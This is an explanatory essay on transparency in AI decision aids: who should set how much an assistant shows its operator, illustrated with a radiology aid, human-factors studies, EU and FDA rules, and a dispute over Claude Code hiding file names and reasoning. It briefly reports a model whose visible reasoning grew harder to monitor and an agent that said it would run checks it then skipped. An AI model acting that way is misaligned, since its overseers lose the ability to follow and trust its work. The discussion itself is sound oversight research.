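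A rule about the amount of information also cannot ensure that the information is useful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newer model's visible reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem, had become harder to monitor. Better performance therefore does not necessarily make displays more informative. A hospital that sets a minimum should test whether the required information helps radiologists reject wrong answers.

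### A teacher needs to see what the system has learned

The radiologist also teaches the aid by correcting its wrong answers, but this does not show her what it has learned. Suppose that patients on the emergency ward are often seriously ill, and the aid has learned to flag any scan from the ward's portable machine. Many of these flags will be right. Each time she accepts one, she confirms an answer that the aid reached for a bad reason, and she may unknowingly reinforce this pattern. If she could see that the aid was responding to marks left by the machine, she would know that something was wrong even though the answer was correct.

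In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010), Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz tried to show human teachers what a robot still had to learn. Their robot, Simon, learned symbols made of coloured paper shapes, such as a "snowman" (a small circle above a large one). It used *active learning*, in which a system picks the example that would teach it most and asks a person about it.

Simon could not speak, so it asked with gestures. It pointed at the shape it wanted the teacher to replace, looked towards a group of possible replacements and lit its ears in the colour it wanted. When the teacher tested it and it was unsure of the answer, it shrugged. Seven of the nine people in the pilot study saw these gestures, while the other two taught a version of Simon that only nodded or shook its head.

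Only two of the seven understood what Simon was asking for. They averaged about 20 minutes to teach it all four symbols, and it learned them with an average accuracy of 94%. The other five misread the gestures, and some thought that red ears meant Simon was angry. These five took longer than the two people who saw no gestures (32 minutes compared with about 25), and more of their examples taught Simon nothing new (30% compared with 16%). Chao and colleagues suspect that the gestures gave these five the wrong idea of how Simon learned. The people who saw no gestures had to keep track of the examples themselves, so they worked through the shapes more systematically.

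With so few people, none of these differences was statistically significant. The study does show how an unclear display can fail a teacher and why a teacher might want a better one. The only participant who followed all of Simon's requests was confident, correctly, that it had learned every symbol perfectly. The other eight participants' estimates of how well Simon had learned bore no relation to how well it actually had. Some believed it was only halfway to learning a symbol it already knew perfectly.

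#### Explanations from early and late models

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) compared how explanations affect the people teaching a model at two stages of its training. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants labeled the cases with the least certain predictions, and the model was retrained after every label.

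The analysis covers 36 people in three equal groups. One group saw only the details of each case, and another also saw the model's prediction. The third saw the prediction and an explanation, which was a bar chart of the five details that had most influenced the prediction. Everyone answered 20 questions from an early model and 20 from a late one, in random order. The early model had learned from two examples and was right little more than half the time. The late model had learned from 200 more and was right about 80% of the time.

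The explanations helped people tell the poor early model from the good late one. People who saw explanations rated their trust at 2.42 out of 5 for the early model and 2.99 for the late one. People who saw only the details of each case gave ratings of 3.14 and 3.00, so they trusted the early model slightly more. Since both groups trusted the late model about equally, the benefit came almost entirely from lower trust in the early one. The experiment therefore supports showing explanations while a system is poor more strongly than it supports keeping them once the system is good.

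Explanations did not make either model more accurate. In all three groups, 20 answers improved the early model by 12 to 14 percentage points and the late model by almost nothing. This may be because the explanations affected people differently. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing an explanation helped people who were good at the task give better answers, but made people who were worse at it more likely to accept a wrong prediction. The model then treated those mistakes as correct examples.

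Another possible reason is that the model could not use much of what the participants teaching it noticed. In 81 comments, participants asked for a detail to be given more or less weight, often because the model gave too much weight to marital status. In another 28, they suggested removing a detail, adding one or reversing its effect, and some were surprised that the model treated being female as evidence against a high income. People who saw no explanation mostly commented on occupation. The model learned only from answers about income, so none of these comments changed it. Explanations might help more if teachers could correct the model's reasons as well as its answers.

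The best reply to the teaching argument is that a good system learns less from each correction. As the model improved, its queries also covered harder cases. Participants answered 62% to 67% of the early model's queries correctly, but only 54% to 59% of the late model's. By that stage, participants were doing little better than guessing on these cases, and their answers no longer improved the model.

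An experienced teacher also doesn't need to see everything on every case. A monthly summary could show the radiologist which features influence the aid more than before, with a few scans on which its answer has changed. That could reveal its tendency to flag scans from the portable machine more clearly than hundreds of separate explanations would. When the hospital replaces its scanner, the aid has a lot to relearn, and she would have good reason to bring back the full display while she corrects it.

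### Other people need records

Two years after the aid misses a tumour, the hospital may want to know why. The investigator needs to find out which version of the model was running, what it advised and what the radiologist did. Running the scan through the aid again may not help, because the aid has since learned from thousands of corrections and could give a different answer. Managers, regulators and patients may need similar information, although none of them saw the display.

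The European Union's AI Act sets several requirements of this kind for *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many systems used in areas such as recruitment and education. Article 13 requires providers, which develop these systems or have them developed, to make the systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks. The instructions must describe any changes the provider has already planned and their effect on performance.

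Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its capacities and limits, notice unexpected performance, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. These oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. In the hospital, a feedback loop could begin when the aid calls a suspicious shadow harmless and the radiologist agrees. If her agreement becomes a training example, the aid will be more likely to repeat the mistake. The experiment by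 Ghai and colleagues suggests that explanations could make such a loop worse when the person giving the answers knows little about the task.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law regulates.

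The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to get a new authorisation before making a significant change to a medical device, which would be impractical for a model that changes often. The manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out changes in advance. In guidance first finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Manufacturers should also state whether updates will be automatic, and whether they will reach every device or differ between hospitals.

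The FDA also recommends that manufacturers tell users about these changes. They should state on the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, update the labelling as they make changes, and explain in the protocol how users will learn about each update. These recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer cannot use a plan that the FDA has not authorised.

The best reply to the argument from records is that keeping information, providing it and displaying it constantly are separate duties. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and the organisations that control the logs must generally keep them for at least six months. A hospital could meet that duty with logs that the radiologist never sees. It could receive the provider's instructions in a manual and news of an update by email. Article 14 comes closest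 to regulating what is on the screen, because it requires that operators be able to notice unexpected performance and interpret outputs, which they cannot do without adequate information, but it does not require the system to display its reasons all the time.

The law therefore supports a high minimum for records much more strongly than a high minimum for displays. A system that displays very little may still have to store a lot, and it should do so when it makes the decision, because nobody may be able to reconstruct the model's reasons after further training. If the transparency level can change, the log should also record which level was in use, so that an investigator could tell whether the radiologist overlooked a warning about poor image quality or was never shown one.

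## The case for letting the operator set the level

A hospital could let the radiologist choose how much the scan aid shows her, since it can log everything the aid does whatever is on her screen. She is responsible for the decision, and she often knows things about the patient, the day's workload and her own abilities that nobody has entered into the software.

### Forms of operator control

With a *standing preference*, the radiologist sets the display once and it stays that way until she changes it. She might keep the coloured patch on every flag but switch off the record of last month's errors. A preference can also include conditions, such as a full display for every scan from the emergency ward.

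With a *choice for each decision*, the operator picks the short or full display as she opens each scan. Participants in the vehicle task had a similar choice for each mission, but Tatasciore and colleagues found that it made them no more accurate than a fixed display.

With *details on demand*, as in progressive disclosure, the screen stays sparse and the operator opens the explanation for a particular flag when she wants it. Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, suggest several versions for a military system that recommends how to deal with small hostile drones. An operator could tap a drone on the map to see which actions the rules of engagement allow against it, or ask aloud why the rules forbid a particular action.

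### What the operator knows

Suppose the aid flags two scans with the same confidence. One patient will have another scan in three months anyway, and the other has surgery tomorrow. The radiologist might be a chest specialist covering for a colleague who reads spines, or she might be near the end of a night shift. These facts affect how useful an explanation is to her, but a rule inside the aid could use only those that someone had recorded.

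The value of a display is V = (1 − *p*)*dL* − *c*, and the operator knows some of these terms better than others. She is usually the best judge of *L*, the loss from a missed error, and of *c*, the time that reading takes from her other work. She may also have some idea of *d*, her chance of catching an error once she sees the reasons. But she can't see 1 − *p*, the chance that this particular answer is wrong, and the aid's confidence estimate may be her best evidence about it. So she needs some information about confidence before she can sensibly decide whether to ask for more.

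Operators also differ from one another. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (2018), Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues studied how people's ability to control their attention affects the level of automation they prefer. A more basic difference is that some operators use screen readers and cannot glance at a crowded display, because the software either reads the text aloud or leaves it out.

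People may also pay more attention to information they have asked for. When the radiologist opens the coloured patch, she probably has a question in mind, such as whether the aid has mistaken a blood vessel for a tumour. If the patch appears on every scan, she usually has no such question when she sees it. Consistent with this argument, Springer's participants looked longer at the coloured words when they had disagreed with the gauge.

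A radiologist who agrees with a diagnostic aid's wrong answer has no reason to ask for an explanation. She could set the aid to also show her the explanation for one scan in twenty, chosen at random. If she reads 50 scans a day and the aid is right on 98% of them, she would see the explanation for a wrong answer only about once in 20 working days, which is far too seldom to protect individual patients. But she would see about 50 explanations a month, including many for answers she accepted, and might notice if the aid started to rely on something irrelevant.

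#### A display that stays the same

An operator-set display should also be predictable. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) warn that if the system decides when automation takes over a task, its behaviour may become unpredictable and leave the operator less aware of the situation. People who value their manual skills may also refuse to let a computer make that decision. They note that several simulation studies found no such loss of awareness, although it was unclear whether this would hold in practice.

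A radiologist who sets how much an aid explains knows that a missing explanation is one she switched off. If the system sets the level, a missing explanation could mean that the aid's confidence is high, or that a rule has wrongly classified her as too busy to read it.

*Teaming with Technology* (2025), a review of research on adaptive automation, supports a narrower version of this argument. It reports that opaque or badly timed switching can erode trust, but that trust is healthier when users can see the changes and quickly override them. The argument is therefore stronger against unexplained changes than against automatic changes in general.

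### The work of choosing

The standard objection is that choosing a level is itself work. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo note that operators gain predictability but take on a higher workload. The extra work can come at a bad time, and they give the example of pilots who have to reprogram a flight computer in the last minutes of a descent because air traffic control has changed the runway. A display with many settings could similarly distract the radiologist just as a difficult scan arrives.

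How much operator control helps depends on its form. Suppose the museum's software tags 98% of photographs correctly, and the cataloguer can again catch half the errors by spending two seconds per photograph reading the information. For most photographs, a wrong tag still wastes 100 seconds. But one photograph in ten will appear in a printed catalogue, where a wrong tag wastes 1,000 seconds. The cataloguer knows which photographs these are, but the software has no list of them. On average, showing the information saves eight seconds for each catalogue photograph and loses one second for each of the others.

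| What the museum does | Seconds gained per thousand photographs |
|---|---|
| Shows the information for every photograph | −100 |
| Never shows it | 0 |
| Has her choose a level for every photograph, at one second per choice | −200 |
| Lets her open it for the catalogue photographs, at one second each | +700 |
| Lets her set a rule to show it for the catalogue photographs | +800, minus the time to set the rule |

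These numbers are again invented, but they show that how the operator controls the display can matter more than whether she controls it at all. She does worse choosing the level every time than having no display, even though she always chooses correctly. Opening details on demand works almost as well as a standing rule if she remembers to do it. If she forgets half the time, the gain falls to 350 seconds.

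The operator can therefore do much of the choosing in advance. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend software that lets operators decide before a mission when automation should take over, and cite a system for Army helicopter pilots, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, as a model. They also suggest that the system ask permission before it makes a change. When the scanner's images start to look unfamiliar, for example, the system could send the radiologist a message offering the full display, which she would accept or decline with one press. She would not have to watch for reasons to change the level, although too many messages would also be a burden.

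Some early evidence suggested that operators benefit from this sort of control. The same paper mentions research in which people supervising several unmanned vehicles benefited from being able to delegate tasks to automation, but adds that nobody yet knew whether the benefits would hold under heavy workload and stress.

#### When trust determines the setting

Operators may also choose badly. Barber and colleagues warn that control over transparency may make miscalibrated trust worse. An operator who trusts the system too much is likely to turn the display down and so miss the information that might have corrected her. An operator who trusts it too little is likely to leave the display up, which takes more of her time but still lets her learn that the system is better than she thought. Operator control is therefore more dangerous for people who overtrust a system than for people who distrust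 it.

This could happen even to a careful operator. With the hospital's new scanner, the radiologist reasonably chose a sparse display when the aid was 98% reliable. Her setting stays the same when reliability drops to 90%, and she may have switched off the information that would show her the drop.

A minimum level would reduce this risk. Barber and colleagues would give the drone system a base level of task information that operators cannot remove, because they need it to do the job. A minimum that also protected against overtrust would have to include information operators can do without on most days, such as the aid's recent accuracy and a notice when its images or model have changed.

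A newcomer doesn't yet know which information she needs, so the second cataloguer could start with a detailed display and reduce it later. She would still have the final say, but many people never change a default, so whoever picks the starting level will strongly influence what she sees.

### Explaining before or after the task

Sometimes an operator has no time to choose a display or read one. In *Delegation and transparency* (2014), the human factors researcher Christopher Miller argues that it is a mistake to aim for complete transparency during a task, because automation usually can't save people mental work if they have to be aware of everything it is doing and why. He suggests that what the system communicates should depend on what the operator has delegated to it. If the radiologist has told the aid to ignore old scars that appear on earlier scans, she mainly needs to know which marks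 it could not classify with confidence.

In his later work on transparency over time, Miller favours briefings and reviews for busy operators. A briefing beforehand can help an operator predict more of what the system does, so she needs fewer explanations while she is busy. In a review afterwards, she can compare what she expected with what happened and correct her understanding of the system.

In the hospital, the radiologist might spend ten minutes on Monday morning reading about what has changed since the aid last retrained. She might learn that it now flags more small shadows and still does poorly on images from the portable machine. During the week, she would see only the aid's flags and its confidence. On Friday, she could review the cases in which a biopsy contradicted the aid and the reasons it recorded at the time.

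Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had already suggested that a robot's designers consider what people need to know before, during and after they work with it. Barber and colleagues turned these ideas into guidelines for transparency that the operator can increase or decrease at every stage:

- Training explains what the system is for and how its designers meant it to work.
- A briefing before each mission covers how it will approach the task, which methods it uses and how current conditions may affect them.
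- During the mission, the operator can ask for more of the information in the SAT model.
- A review afterwards goes back over what the system did at different points.

For the drone system, SAT level 1 would list the actions that the rules allow or forbid against each drone. Level 2 would add the rule behind each entry, and level 3 would predict how the list will change as the drone moves. The existing system did not show why an action was unavailable. It could also act on its own in some conditions, which confused operators who did not know them. Operators could learn these conditions in a briefing, before they had to react to a drone.

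Barber and colleagues expect operators to need less information during missions as they gain experience, until they need only occasional clarification. This resembles the rule of showing less as familiarity grows, except that operators still get the information at another time.

Moving accuracy information into briefings and reviews has limits. A radiologist can learn from a briefing that the aid performs poorly on images from the portable machine, but not that it is wrong about the third patient this morning. Friday's review may come too late for that patient. If the aid retrains every night, Monday's briefing may be out of date by Thursday. The approach should work best when errors follow a pattern and the system changes at known times.

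The guidelines are also untested. Barber and colleagues propose an experiment with six groups but report no results. One group would have transparency at all four stages, another at none, and each of the other four at all but one. The researchers would compare the groups' trust and reliance over repeated missions. The results could show whether a good briefing makes up for a sparse display, which is what a hospital would most want to know.

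### Claude Code and the missing file names

A dispute among programmers in February 2026 shows how operator control can work in practice. The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, a *coding agent*, which is a program in which a language model searches and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. It works mainly in a terminal, a plain text window. The programmer is the operator, and the transparency level covers how much she sees of the agent's actions and reasoning.

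Anthropic had shortened the default display to show programmers only a count of the files the agent read, such as "Read 4 files", instead of each file's name. Many objected on the forum Hacker News, in a discussion titled *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*.

Boris Cherny (bcherny), who leads the Claude Code team, replied that the model now produced more output than people could comfortably read in a terminal. He said that when the product came out about a year earlier, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before making a mistake, but now it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes days. He expected the problem to grow as the model became more accurate and sessions got longer. He also said that Anthropic had tried the new display internally for over a month and that most users preferred it, but he gave no figures.

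This is close to the argument for showing less as a system improves, but here the developer lowered the level for everyone at once. Cherny thought that better models might eventually justify hiding more, but said, "I don't think we're there yet." Longer sessions also complicate the argument, because an agent that starts with the wrong files wastes much more time if it works for an hour than if it stops after 30 seconds. In the formula, the chance of an error may fall while *L* rises.

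Some of the programmers objected because they wanted to catch such errors early. One had often used the file names to tell when the agent was missing context, and had interrupted to provide it. A chief technology officer explained that in a large company, files containing the word "payment" might belong to different parts of the business. He wanted to see the names in the first three seconds so he could confirm the agent was in the right place and move on to other work. Another programmer wanted the agent's reasoning back because the agent sometimes listed things it needed to check and then didn't check them. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, also pointed out that file names help people catch mistakes before they spread.

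#### The settings Anthropic offered

Programmers could still see the file names by turning on a setting called "verbose mode". Cherny's team had changed this mode to show the names without the fullest output, and had moved the agent's reasoning and other details behind a keyboard shortcut. Programmers could therefore keep the names visible and open the rest when they wanted it.

Many users still didn't find what they wanted. Some assumed that verbose mode would show too much detail, as it had before, and Cherny agreed that the team should probably have renamed it. One programmer had thought nobody else missed the file names, and suggested that the tool display a note on how to get them back. Another found that the shortcut expanded only the last four messages. Others asked for separate controls over reasoning, files and commands, but Cherny wanted to avoid overly specific settings.

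The dispute also weakens the claim that an operator-set display never changes unexpectedly. The display stays the same only if the developer doesn't change the defaults or what each setting means. A hospital could ask its supplier to preserve radiologists' settings through updates and to tell them when an option changes.

Anthropic later stopped showing summaries of the model's reasoning in interactive sessions unless the user turns them on, according to its release notes. Cherny said that most people didn't look at the reasoning and that skipping the summaries made the tool faster. He said the change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. But if the tool never produces a summary, a programmer who wants one after something goes wrong may have nothing to open. To show details on demand, the system therefore has to store them before anyone asks.

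Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of further complaints from developers at workshops in London in May. They worried about who is accountable when agents work with little supervision, and some felt pushed out of the programming process. They also noted that recent versions no longer displayed the agent's reasoning. Either they did not know about the setting that restores the summaries or they did not think it was enough.

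Complaints like these show what some users want, but nobody in the dispute measured whether users who were shown file names caught more errors. The programmers who posted were probably not typical either, since people who were happy with the shorter display had little reason to post.

Programmers now have several ways to set the level. According to Anthropic's settings page, they can turn on verbose mode with a single command. The page also describes settings for individuals, teams and whole companies, so the person who chooses the display is not always the one who uses it. *UI & Display*, an unofficial copy of the documentation, lists a setting that opens each session in a default, verbose or "focus" view.

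Anthropic has also added an optional "Concise" style, in which the agent gives its result first and leaves out the running commentary. A programmer can still ask for a full explanation. Even in this style, error reports, security warnings and requests to confirm destructive actions remain complete. The style therefore keeps a minimum level of disclosure, which covers information that a programmer might not know to ask for until after the damage had occurred.

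## The case for letting the system set the level

Claude Code's Concise style shortens routine results but not warnings, so how much it shows already depends on what is at stake. Automatic transparency extends this idea to a system's reasons, confidence and likely errors.

One argument for letting the system set the level is that operators may struggle to tell when they need an explanation. An operator has to decide whether to open an explanation before she knows what it contains, and the advice she most needs to question may look reasonable. A radiologist with 50 scans to read also has little time to work out which ones deserve a closer look at the aid's reasoning. Software can work this out for every scan while she reads.

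Software can also use measurements that she doesn't have. The aid could compare each new image with the ones it learned from, count how often biopsies contradicted it, and record how often she accepts its answers. On the first morning with the new scanner, it might detect that the images differ from those it learned from and restore the full display before she had noticed any errors.

### What could trigger a change

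An automatic display needs a *trigger*, a measurement that makes it show more or less. Designers can choose from at least five, and each can miss something important.

*Measured reliability* is how often the system has recently been right. Its weakness is delay. Suppose the hospital learns the truth about one scan in twenty within a month. At 50 scans a day, 20 working days yield 50 checked scans. The aid would get about one of these wrong at 98% reliability and about five at 90%. A rule that restored the full display after four errors would miss the drop to 90% about a quarter of the time. By then, the radiologist would have read a thousand scans, about 100 of them with wrong answers from the aid. Biopsies also tend to follow flags rather than all-clears, so the hospital would discover false flags sooner than missed tumours.

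A trigger based on the system's *confidence* in the case at hand responds immediately. The information was worth the cataloguer's time when the chance of an error exceeded 4%. Software that estimated this chance for each photograph could show the information above that point and hide it below. This might pick out the damaged prints without anyone having to sort them. However, the trigger misses errors made with high confidence, and systems differ in how well they estimate their own reliability.

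The threshold depends on the stakes. A wrong tag in the printed catalogue wastes 1,000 seconds instead of 100, so the threshold for those photographs falls to 0.4%. Some stakes depend on the advice itself. If a false all-clear does more harm than a false flag, the aid could always show more when it gives an all-clear. But it cannot take into account a surgery planned for tomorrow unless somebody has recorded it.

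A system can estimate its operator's trust from how often she agrees with its advice, but this becomes harder as the advice improves. If the system is 80% reliable, a radiologist who catches half of its errors and never rejects a correct answer will disagree on about one scan in ten, so 30 agreements in a row would suggest that she had stopped checking. At 98% reliability, she will disagree on about one in a hundred, and equally strong evidence would take about 300 scans, or six working days.

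*Workload* is also hard to estimate. A slow response might mean that the radiologist has too much to do, that the scan is difficult or that she was interrupted. Even an accurate estimate would not settle how much the display should show, because an overloaded operator has less time to read an explanation but may also be more likely to miss an error.

*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* recommends showing such a person less. It models how a person's sense of control over a decision changes with the information they receive. The average rate of change is μ(*I*) = μ₀ − β*I* − γ*I*², where *I* is the amount of information, μ₀ is the natural rate of recovery, and β and γ set how strongly information reduces that rate. With little information, the sense of control recovers. Past a certain amount, it shrinks until the person stops using the system's help. The paper recommends giving information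 while the person's sense of control is high and withholding it when that sense is low.

In simulations, this policy did better than always showing the maximum or the minimum. However, the model assumes that decisions improve and then get worse as information increases, which favors intermediate amounts. That work included no tests of the policy on people. In the hospital, the policy could also leave the radiologist with the least help at the end of a night shift, when she might need it most.

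### A display that responds to trust and workload

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, engineers at Purdue University tested an automatic display on people playing an online search game. Each mission had 15 buildings, and each building had an even chance of containing gunmen. Before entering a building, participants chose light armour, which let them search it in 3 seconds, or heavy armour, which took 7. Anyone in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds to injury. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended one type of armour. It was right 70% of the time, but participants did not know this.

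At low transparency, participants saw only whether the robot had detected gunmen and which armour it recommended. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger the robot's sensors had measured. High transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could interpret for themselves.

With these penalties, participants who wore heavy armour every time would have finished sooner than those who always followed the robot's recommendations. When it recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so taking its advice added 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. To benefit from the robot, participants had to recognise its bad recommendations, and the thermal images could help them do that.

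#### How the model works

The engineers chose the transparency level with a *partially observable Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process describes something that moves between a few states. The chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the action, and each move brings a reward or a penalty. The aim is to choose the actions that bring the highest total reward over time. The process is partially observable if the decision-maker can't see the states directly and must infer them from clues, as a doctor infers an infection from a high temperature.

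In this game, the hidden states were the participant's trust and workload, each either low or high. The clues were whether the participant agreed with the robot and how long they took to respond. An "action" in the model consisted of the robot's current recommendation, whether its previous one had been right, and the transparency level. The system could choose only the transparency level.

The engineers estimated the model's probabilities from 196 people, who each played one mission at every level. In the model, a new participant has an 87% chance of starting with high trust. People with high trust agree with the robot about 98% of the time, and those with low trust disagree more than 99% of the time. Response times average about 0.7 seconds at low workload and 3 seconds at high workload.

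To update its 87% estimate of the chance that trust is high, the system first predicts how the recommendation and display will affect trust. For illustration, suppose 80% of people with high trust would keep it and 50% of those with low trust would gain it. The predicted chance of high trust is then 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.5, or about 76%.

Next, the participant responds. If *h* is the predicted chance of high trust and the participant disagrees, the new estimate is:

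h′ = 0.021h / (0.021h + 0.997(1 − h))

With *h* at 0.76, this comes to about 6%. If the participant had agreed, the estimate would have risen to more than 99%. Because one response can change the estimate this much, "trust" in this model is close to a record of whether the participant has just agreed, which is much narrower than the attitude that Lee and See describe.

The system updates its estimate of workload in the same way, treating a response faster than about 1.2 seconds as evidence of low workload. It then compares the three transparency levels for the next building. The engineers had already calculated the expected total reward for each level in each combination of trust and workload. The system weights those totals by its current estimates and picks the level with the highest average.

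This method assumes, as a shortcut, that the person's true state will become known after the next step. A system using this method will therefore never change the display to learn more about its operator. For example, it would not show a radiologist an extra explanation just to find out whether she still reads them.

#### The three policies and their results

The rewards combined two goals. The first was to lose little time to searching and injuries, which depends on choosing the right armour, and the second was to choose quickly. The engineers tried three policies, which gave the first goal a weight of 0.50, 0.91 or 0.95 and the second goal the rest. At 0.95, a second lost to searching or injury counts 19 times as much as a second spent deciding.

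The policy with equal weights mostly used medium transparency and never showed the thermal images, because they slowed people down too much. The other two policies showed the images when the participant very probably had high trust, since such a participant was the most likely to follow a bad recommendation. Of these two, the 0.95 policy showed them more often.

After excluding people with extremely slow responses, the engineers tested the policies on two further groups, of 100 and 97 participants. Among the fixed displays, people chose armour best with high transparency, followed by medium and then low, but they decided faster with low and medium. All three automatic policies fell between fixed high and fixed low transparency on both measures. With the 0.91 policy, people chose better but more slowly than with fixed medium transparency.

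No automatic policy beat the best fixed display on accuracy or on speed. The policies offered a choice of compromises between the two. Someone who cared only about correct decisions would have done best to leave the thermal images on. The engineers did not compare the policies with a display that switched levels at random, so it is unclear how much of the policies' effect came from responding to the person and how much from showing the images some of the time.

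#### A robot that never improved

The robot stayed 70% reliable throughout, and the model's only record of the robot's past performance was whether the last recommendation had been right. The model therefore cannot represent a year of gradual improvement, or distinguish an operator who has seen one correct answer from one who has seen a thousand. A designer could enter a higher reliability when calculating the rewards, but the estimates of how people react would still come from people who had used a 70% reliable robot.

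The game's penalties suggest what would happen with a more accurate robot. With the 70% robot, a display that revealed the truth about every building could save up to 2 seconds per building, compared with the best a person could do without it. With a 98% robot, it could save only 0.2 seconds, and studying seven images would probably take longer than that, so a policy recalculated for that robot would probably show very little. The model could thus produce the rule of showing less as a system improves, at least where the penalties for errors are no larger than in this game.

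Applying the model in a hospital would be harder, because it requires feedback on whether the previous recommendation was right. In the game, that feedback came as soon as the participant entered the building, but for a scan it could take weeks.

### Opposite reactions to the same trust

A system can also ask operators how much they trust it. In *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, Wang (2023) did this in a simulated wilderness search for a lost person.

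In a first experiment, 25 students used four maps of where the person might be. They rated a heat map as easier to understand than a more detailed map of possible routes, and each round of the search took them about a third longer with the route map than with the heat map. They tended to need fewer rounds with either map than with the simplest one. Since no single map was best on every measure, Wang suggested varying the amount of detail.

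In the second experiment, 38 people worked with a drone that planned its own path. The sparsest display showed the path over a map with rings for the person's probable location. The fullest showed a heat map and the terrain, with coloured cones to explain why the drone would fly higher or lower in each place. After every trial, participants rated their trust in the drone's planning. They used three fixed displays and one automatic display, which followed this rule:

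- Begin by adding detail.
- If trust is rising, leave the display as it is.
- If trust has levelled off, add more detail.
- Once the display is at its fullest and trust is steady, start removing detail.
- Keep the sparsest display until trust falls, then change direction.

With the automatic display, trust grew about as fast and levelled off about as high as with the fullest fixed display, and participants had less information to look at. Wang had predicted that the automatic display would do better than the fixed ones, but when participants rated their overall trust after each set of trials, their ratings were highest with the fullest fixed display. Among the fixed displays, trust grew most slowly and stayed lowest with the middle one. This is awkward for a rule that moves one step at a time, because it has to pass through the middle display to get from the least information to the most.

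When trust is high and steady, Wang's rule removes detail, while the Purdue policies that put most weight on correct decisions add it by showing the thermal images. Wang's rule is meant to build and keep trust, whereas those policies are meant to stop people from following bad advice. Knowing only that a display "adapts to trust" is therefore little help in predicting what it will do.

An earlier experiment from Purdue shows why the choice of aim matters. *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback* (Akash, Reid and Jain, 2019) describes one policy that rewarded only high trust and low workload, and another that also penalised wrong decisions. The game was similar, but searching a building took 15 seconds with protective gear and 5 without, and an injury added two minutes. The robot was right 80% of the time.

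When this robot advised against protective gear, following its advice took 29 seconds on average, because it led to an injury one time in five. Wearing the gear anyway took 15 seconds. If a display led people to trust this advice, they would spend 14 more seconds per building. After testing both policies, Akash and colleagues concluded that raising trust does not always help, and that designers should aim for good performance at the particular task.

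The hospital's new scanner would expose another weakness in Wang's rule. Because the rule relies on the radiologist's trust, it would bring back detail, as it should, only if she noticed the extra errors and trusted the system less. If she missed them, her trust would remain steady and the display would stay sparse.

### Asking before making a change

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested whether a system should ask for consent before it acts. In the US Army study, 24 aviators did four tasks at once in a simple simulator: responding to warning lights, retuning radios, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. The system moved to automate a task when estimated workload was too high, and to give one back when it was too low.

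In voluntary sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest the change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced sessions, the system made the change and the aviator could not reverse it. Half the sessions also included a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for acting. The system never adjusted how much this panel showed, so the study is more about how to make automatic changes than when to show information.

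Voluntary handovers helped aviators understand the wider situation. When the researchers froze the simulation and asked questions such as which tasks had recently been automated, average scores were 0.82 and 0.85 out of 1 in the voluntary conditions, but 0.57 and 0.70 in the forced ones. Aviators in the voluntary conditions also did better on the radio task, but were somewhat worse at reporting the immediate state of the controls.

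The researchers also concluded that voluntary handovers improved trust. Their main evidence is that aviators spent less time watching the fuel task while it was automated. Trust questionnaires showed no reliable difference. Watching less is also not clearly good when the automation scores only about 80%.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparency panel increased workload, and they recommended hiding it by default and offering it on demand. Their averages don't clearly support this. Aviators rated their workload about the same with and without the panel, and they scored higher with it on multitasking and monitoring the lights. On questions about what would happen next, they averaged 0.54 and 0.72 with the panel and 0.21 and 0.36 without it, but they scored lower with the panel on questions about the wider situation. The study is therefore poor evidence for hiding information, although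 consent improved understanding both with and without the panel.

The study also shows how hard it is to measure workload outside a simulator. Vogl and colleagues triggered changes using a computer model with data on which tasks were active and which would arrive in the next five seconds. They did not use aviators' heart rate or pupil size because such signals are noisy and vary between people. A hospital could not supply the data on upcoming tasks, because it doesn't know in advance when a radiologist will be interrupted.

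### Unexpected changes

A display that changes by itself can confuse the person reading it. The Purdue policies sometimes switched levels rapidly from one building to the next. The model behind them was built from data on people whose display stayed the same throughout each mission, so it could not predict how anyone would react to the switching. The measured results do include those reactions, but only over missions of 15 buildings.

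Operators may also learn to trust an answer more when the display shows less. If the scan aid hides its reasons whenever it is confident, the radiologist will reasonably conclude that an answer shown without reasons is safe. When the aid is confident but wrong, she would then see no explanation and have no reason to look for one.

Several design choices could reduce these problems. The aid could change the display only between scans and keep each kind of information in a fixed place, so that she could see when something was missing. It could also notify her of each change, with a message such as "Full display restored because new images differ from training images" after the scanner is replaced. Vogl and colleagues similarly recommend that when automation has to act without the pilot's consent, it should give a clear justification and let the pilot quickly take back control.

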